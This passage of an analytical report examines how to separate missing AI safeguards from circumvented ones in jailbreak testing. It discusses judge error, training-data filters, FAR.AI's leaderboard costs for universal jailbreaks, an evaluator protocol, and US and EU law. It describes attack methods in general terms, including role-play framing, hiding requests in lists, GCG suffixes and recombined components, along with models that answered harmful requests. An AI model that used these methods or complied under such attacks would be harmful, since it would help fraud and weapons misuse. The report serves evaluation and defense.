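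Judge errors distort the individual cells even more. If a model always responds safely, every request belongs in *d*. But with a false violating rate of 29.7% in both conditions and independent mistakes, about 21% of its requests would appear in *b* and another 21% in *c*. Its measured bypass rate would be about 30%, although no attack had worked. Goel and colleagues suggest that a lot of movement in both directions means a model's ordinary safety and its resistance to attacks are fairly independent, but with a judge this unreliable, much of that movement could be noise.

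### Keeping only the circumvented cases

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) selected examples of circumvention directly to build training data for *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They took harmful requests from HarmBench and made several attacked versions of each, for example by asking the model to play a role or by hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones. They then paired each plain request with its attacked versions and kept only the pairs in *b*, where the model refused the plain version and answered the attacked one.

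The filter matters because the more effective of the two methods tested against jailbreaks trains the model to respond to an attacked prompt exactly as it responded to the plain one. This teaches the model to refuse the attacked version if it refused the plain request, but would teach it to be consistently unsafe if it had answered. With the filter in place, this method cut the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%, though the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful.

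The filter left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the original model refused. This count doesn't measure how easily attacks get past a model's safeguards, because a model that answers every plain request would leave no examples, and so would a model that no attack works on. Calculating a bypass rate also requires the number of plain refusals that held up under attack (*d*), but the filter discards those cases.

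Because the filter requires a refusal, it doesn't count a base model's useless answer to a plain request as a sign of a safeguard. But it may still count some chance results as successful attacks. If a model refuses a request only half the time, a single refusal without the attack followed by an answer under attack is weak evidence that the attack did anything.

### A baseline for closed models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) published a more careful baseline than most jailbreak studies do. They wrote 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half were technical requests that experts had checked, and half stated a harmful aim more openly. Before using any attack, they sent each request ten times to each of four closed models and counted it as answered if any of the ten responses passed all their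 checks.

Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 requests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Seven of the requests Grok answered were among the 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear threats, a direct compliance rate of 19% on that set.

With rates this low, a high attack success rate (ASR) is good evidence of circumvention. The researchers call an attack "universal" if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. Even on the set where Grok did worst, such an attack must have succeeded on at least 69% of the requests that Grok initially handled safely. Among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, the researchers found 63 universal attacks on Grok, 18 on Gemini, and none on the Claude and GPT models.

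In a separate task, each model labeled the requests as harmful or harmless without answering them. Grok labeled all 36 of the radiological and nuclear requests as harmful, including the seven it answered. This suggests that its safeguards sometimes failed on these requests, and makes it more likely that someone had trained the model to recognize them.

The baseline also recorded which requests the API blocked before the model could respond. Anthropic's API blocked every plain request to Claude Fable 5, so the zero measures the whole service and doesn't show whether the model would have refused by itself.

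### A protocol for evaluators

An evaluator who wants to separate absent safeguards from circumvented ones can follow five steps.

1. State the policy and the system boundary. The policy should specify which answers count as harmful, in enough detail that two people would usually agree. Artificial Analysis makes this easier by limiting its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaving out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment. The boundary should specify the model version, the system prompt, the filters and the settings, and all of these should stay the same throughout the test. Reasoning mode is an easy one to overlook. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, turning it on lowered the plain safe-response rate of one model, Pangu-Embedded-7B, from 99.8% to 75.0%.

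2. Check capability. The evaluator should ask harmless questions that need similar knowledge and skill. If the model cannot answer them, its failure to give harmful answers is not evidence of a safeguard. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* describes a test in which GPT-4o and o1 both got 70% to 75% of questions about hazardous chemistry right, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. Lack of knowledge cannot explain that difference. The evaluator should also put the harmless questions in the attack's format, to check whether the attack does more than supply a usable format.

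3. Send the direct requests with the same number of tries as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also reporting the baseline for a single try, and a curve showing how success grows with the number of tries. For each plain request that fails, the evaluator should record whether a filter blocked it, the model refused it or the answer was simply useless. A second batch of plain requests will show how many apparent bypasses come from luck.

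4. Use one judge, and check it against human labels in both conditions. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses and found that their judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. It missed 11% in cybersecurity and 33% in biology, so the errors should be broken down by topic as well. All 600 responses came from jailbreak attempts, so a complete check would add responses to plain requests. Nguyen and colleagues also advise against using the model that guided the attack as the final judge. If the judge refuses to grade some responses, a person should grade them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the judge refused mostly where the attack had worked, and counting its refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the ASR by 7 to 9 points.

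5. Report all four cells for each attack, as counts. Readers can calculate the direct compliance rate, the ASR, the net change and the bypass rate from the counts, but nobody can recover the counts from an ASR. The requests that worked only under attack should be split by why the plain version failed, because only those that a filter or a trained refusal stopped are evidence of circumvention.

For the model that rose from 90% to 92%, such a report might show that, with one try each way, 90 of 100 requests got harmful answers both directly and under attack, 2 only under attack, none only when asked directly, and 8 neither way. It might also show that, when asked the 2 directly, the model refused one and misunderstood the other. At most one request in a hundred would then be evidence that the attack circumvented a safeguard.

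## Does the distinction matter if the harmful answer is the same?

The distinction doesn't matter to the victim, because a phone script for defrauding pensioners works equally well whether a base model wrote it on request or someone tricked a hosted chatbot into writing it. Finding out why each plain request failed takes a lot of extra work, and anyone who cares mainly about harm could reasonably ask why evaluators should bother. The distinction matters more to people who have to fix the system or judge the company that built it.

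### The case for ignoring it

Someone who wants a harmful answer will usually take the easiest route to it. Let *S* be the set of systems that could give this person a good enough answer, and let *c*<sub>i</sub> be the cost of getting it from system *i*, counting money, time and risk. The attacker then has to pay only

$$\min_{i\in S} c_i$$

If any system in the set has no safeguard against the request, this minimum is close to zero. On this view, an absent safeguard is the bottom of a scale, and the point where a safeguard first exists has no special significance. Asking Llama 2 the same question 100 times costs slightly more, copying a prompt from social media takes a few minutes, and finding a new attack on a well-defended chatbot may cost thousands of dollars.

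In FAR.AI's tests, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals were so easy to get past that leaving out its refusal training would have saved an attacker very little effort.

The formula also implies that strengthening one system achieves nothing while an equally useful one that is easier to exploit is available. FAR.AI makes a similar argument in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). If one model refuses someone, they will probably try several others, so the security of the ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest models available.

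### What a jailbreak costs

The leaderboard, which FAR.AI launched in July 2026, ranks models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on most requests in a domain. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and wrote software that recombined them into many different attacks. They ran several hundred thousand prompts against four closed models, then estimated what an attacker using the same software would need to spend.

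Finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every domain, cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and finding one that worked only for cyberattacks cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, about 240 times the price for Grok. Some of the building blocks that worked came from public forums and code repositories, where anyone could find them in about 15 minutes.

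A price like this depends heavily on how rare successful attacks are. In the simplest case, testing one combination of techniques costs *k*, a share *u* of the combinations are universal, and the attacker tries them at random. The average cost of finding one is then

$$\frac{k}{u}$$

Based on Timm and colleagues' counts, an attacker would need about 16 tries for Grok and 56 for Gemini. None of their 1,000 random combinations was universal against the Claude and GPT models, but at 95% confidence, the true share of universal combinations could still be as high as about 0.3%, or one in 330.

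FAR.AI calls its prices optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, which would cut the average cost of finding one to about a tenth if each test cost the same. The researchers also held back some attacks.

### What the price leaves out

The price covers finding an attack, but many people who use jailbreaks never have to find one. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, others can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it. FAR.AI says its figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices.

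The figures also don't apply to someone who wants only one answer. Grok answered a few plain requests, and anyone who wanted one of those answers could have had it for almost nothing. The risk of getting caught is harder to price. Agarwal lost access to OpenAI's service, and a criminal might face worse consequences.

The leaderboard estimates only the costs in the first formula, not how much help each model can give. A $24 attack on a model that writes poor exploits may be worth less to a criminal than a $14,000 attack on one that writes excellent ones. In that formula, capability determines which systems belong in *S*.

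An attacker can also choose from many models that the leaderboard does not rank, including open-weight models whose refusals somebody has already removed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is capable at hacking tasks, and its refusals are easy to get past. If an attacker can run Kimi, raising the price of jailbreaking Grok from $58 to $14,000 would help only with tasks that Kimi and the other cheap options can't do.

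These omissions make the leaderboard an incomplete measure of risk, but they don't show that the distinction between absent and circumvented safeguards matters. The cost view seems right for estimating the danger to the public, because all of the omissions could be added to the costs or to *S* without asking whether a safeguard ever existed.

### Which repair would help?

The distinction matters to someone trying to reduce the danger, because the two cases need different fixes. Suppose two companies' chatbots write a script for a phone scam. One has no safeguard against fraud, so its developer needs to add a filter or some training examples. The other refuses until someone sets the request in a story, so its developer needs to make the existing safeguard recognize disguised requests.

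A fix that works on the second chatbot may do nothing for the first. For example, the more effective method that Irpan and colleagues tested depends on the model refusing the plain request, so it would only teach the first chatbot to write the script more consistently.

The price of attacking a model doesn't show which repair it needs. The $24 it cost to get Grok's help with cyberattacks could reflect a gap in what its safeguards cover or a filter that is easy to bypass. Grok's responses to harmful requests made without a jailbreak are more informative. It answered so few of them that most of its problem must be safeguards that failed under attack.

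FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found is fixable, since each belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defense. But the researchers built their attacks from known techniques, so they were unlikely to find many weaknesses of any other kind. Choosing the right defense also depends on knowing how each attack worked, which a dollar figure alone doesn't show.

The same problem arises when researchers test a defense. The earlier model answered 90% of harmful requests when asked directly and 92% under attack. A filter that recognized the attack's wording could cut the attack success rate to zero but leave the direct compliance rate at 90%, so an attacker would drop the attack and ask directly.

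Even someone who cares only about how much effort it takes to get a harmful answer therefore needs the results for plain requests, because asking directly may take the least effort. Neither an attack success rate nor a Resilience Gap alone can show whether it does.

### What the failure says about the developer

A developer who says a model refuses to help with fraud is wrong if the model usually helps when someone asks plainly. If the model helps only after an elaborate attack, the statement may fairly describe normal use, though the claim that it "cannot be used for fraud" would still be false.

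The distinction also matters for judging what the developer did. A circumvented safeguard shows that somebody tried to prevent the answer, while a missing one may be an oversight or a deliberate choice. That choice is not always negligent. For example, a company has a good reason to leave out safeguards when it gives a helpful-only model to a few trusted testers.

Judged by FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a developer whose filter fails against a prompt from a public forum doesn't deserve much more credit than one who never built a filter. The standard, published alongside the leaderboard, lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand and relies entirely on defenses that other developers already use. A model that passes isn't necessarily secure, but one that fails can be broken by known techniques that better engineering and reasonable investment would have stopped.

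FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. A government that did so could reject both developers without deciding which had behaved worse. The distinction would matter again if it asked the developers to fix the problem.

The distinction can also matter when judging the user. Someone who disguises a refused request and sends it again knows that the system was supposed to stop them, while someone who gets the same answer from a base model by asking once has had no such warning, even if their purpose is just as bad.

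### Circumvention in US copyright law

US copyright law has long had to distinguish getting past a barrier from finding no barrier. Section 1201 of the copyright statute, as printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 121*, forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The Copyright Office exempted iPhone jailbreaking from this ban in 2010. To circumvent means to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" such a measure without the copyright owner's authority, or to descramble or decrypt a protected work. The definition therefore covers both removed and circumvented safeguards, as this report uses those terms.

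A measure effectively controls access if, in ordinary operation, people must apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to get to the work. Typing a password is a standard example. By this wording, a measure can count even if it is easy to defeat, but there must be a measure to circumvent.

In 2024, supporters of research on the "trustworthiness" of AI asked for an exemption from section 1201 to get past the protections on generative AI systems. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, considered hosted systems whose owners had not authorized the research. She recommended denying the exemption as unnecessary, because section 1201 probably did not prohibit what the researchers were doing (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024).

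| Protection | Does it control access under section 1201? | What researchers did | Was that circumvention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login system | Yes | Opened new accounts with valid credentials | No |
| Limit on the rate of requests | No | Slowed down or changed network addresses | Probably not |
| Filters, system prompts and alignment training | No | Wrote jailbreak prompts | Probably not |
| Alignment training | Probably not | Fine-tuned the model | Probably not |

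The Register contrasted a chatbot's guardrails with a login system, which keeps out everyone without credentials, because a "near infinite variety" of prompts can pass the chatbot's filters and produce an answer. The guardrails are more like a librarian who won't discuss certain subjects than a lock on the library door. The Register also pointed out that guardrails are partly statistical and sometimes fail without an attack. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content without any attack.

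Even if guardrails did control access, the Register doubted that jailbreak prompts would circumvent them. The prompts might defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but the record contained no evidence that the system processed them differently from other prompts. Attacks like GCG, which add seemingly random text to a request, came closest to traditional circumvention, but the Register thought even these might not bypass the training any more than a prompt that succeeds by accident.

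The Register also rejected the comparison with phones, because a jailbreak prompt produces an unwanted answer and doesn't give the user access to an operating system.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency the Register must consult, agreed with most of this analysis. But it thought a jailbreak prompt would circumvent a technological measure if it made a model reveal a system prompt that the model had been trained not to disclose. The Register disagreed. The agency's example is still closer to the statute than a request for a fraud script, because the user is trying to reach hidden text that already exists.

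The researchers' main practical problem was that companies could suspend their accounts, and an exemption from section 1201 would not have prevented that. The Register also worried that granting an exemption could imply that similar conduct without one was illegal, when it probably was not. The Librarian of Congress adopted the Register's recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). An official said in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the denial was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

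### Later cases

The Register's analysis is an agency's view of one record, not a court ruling on jailbreaks. Later decisions about web scraping are only indirectly relevant to it. The Southern District of New York's *Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's circumvention claim against OpenAI. The publisher alleged that OpenAI's crawler had ignored its robots.txt files, which site owners use to tell crawlers what to leave alone. The court held that these files do not effectively control access, as law.co.il's *U.S. Courts Step-In to Rule on Digital Copyright* (2025) reports. A robots.txt file is rather like a usage policy with no filter behind it, since a crawler can ignore the instruction without bypassing a technical barrier.

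Reddit had more success with a scraping claim against SerpApi and another defendant. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court found that Reddit had plausibly alleged that both defendants circumvented access controls. It also held that a copyright holder need only have authorized access controls broadly, not the particular one the defendant got past. A California court had dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi because Google had not alleged enough about its license terms. Neither decision was about a model's safeguards.

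A complaint from February 2025 comes closer. OpenEvidence, an AI medical information platform, accused a competitor, Pathway Medical, of using stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks to obtain trade secrets. The complaint included a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law that introduced section 1201. These are allegations, and the stolen credentials could complicate the claim because, as the Register noted in 2024, most district courts do not treat using valid credentials without permission as circumvention.

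The Copyright Office is considering exemptions that would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The first comments on ten proposed classes are due on December 7, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The existing exemption for good-faith security research is up for renewal (*Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, U.S. Copyright Office). In 2024 the Register declined to interpret that exemption as covering research on AI trustworthiness.

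The legal definition is a poor guide to what AI researchers should call circumvention. By the Register's reasoning, talking a chatbot out of its refusal training probably isn't circumvention, though most AI researchers would say it is. The statute is still a useful model in one way, because anyone alleging circumvention has to identify the measure before showing that someone got past it.

### The EU's code of practice

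The European Union's rules address safeguards through duties on developers. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, describes the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter is for providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", so it probably wouldn't cover a small base model that writes fraud scripts.

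Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recognize the importance of continuously assessing how well their safeguards against systemic risk work. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report on those risks and safeguards before putting a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That report could reveal a missing safeguard, while a weak one might show up only in later testing. But neither duty, as described, has separate rules for missing safeguards and those an attacker defeats.

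The deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. BCLP lists a deadline of two days if a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If someone used a model to shut down a power grid, the company would have two days to report it, whether the attacker had spent $14,000 on a jailbreak or had just asked the model for help.
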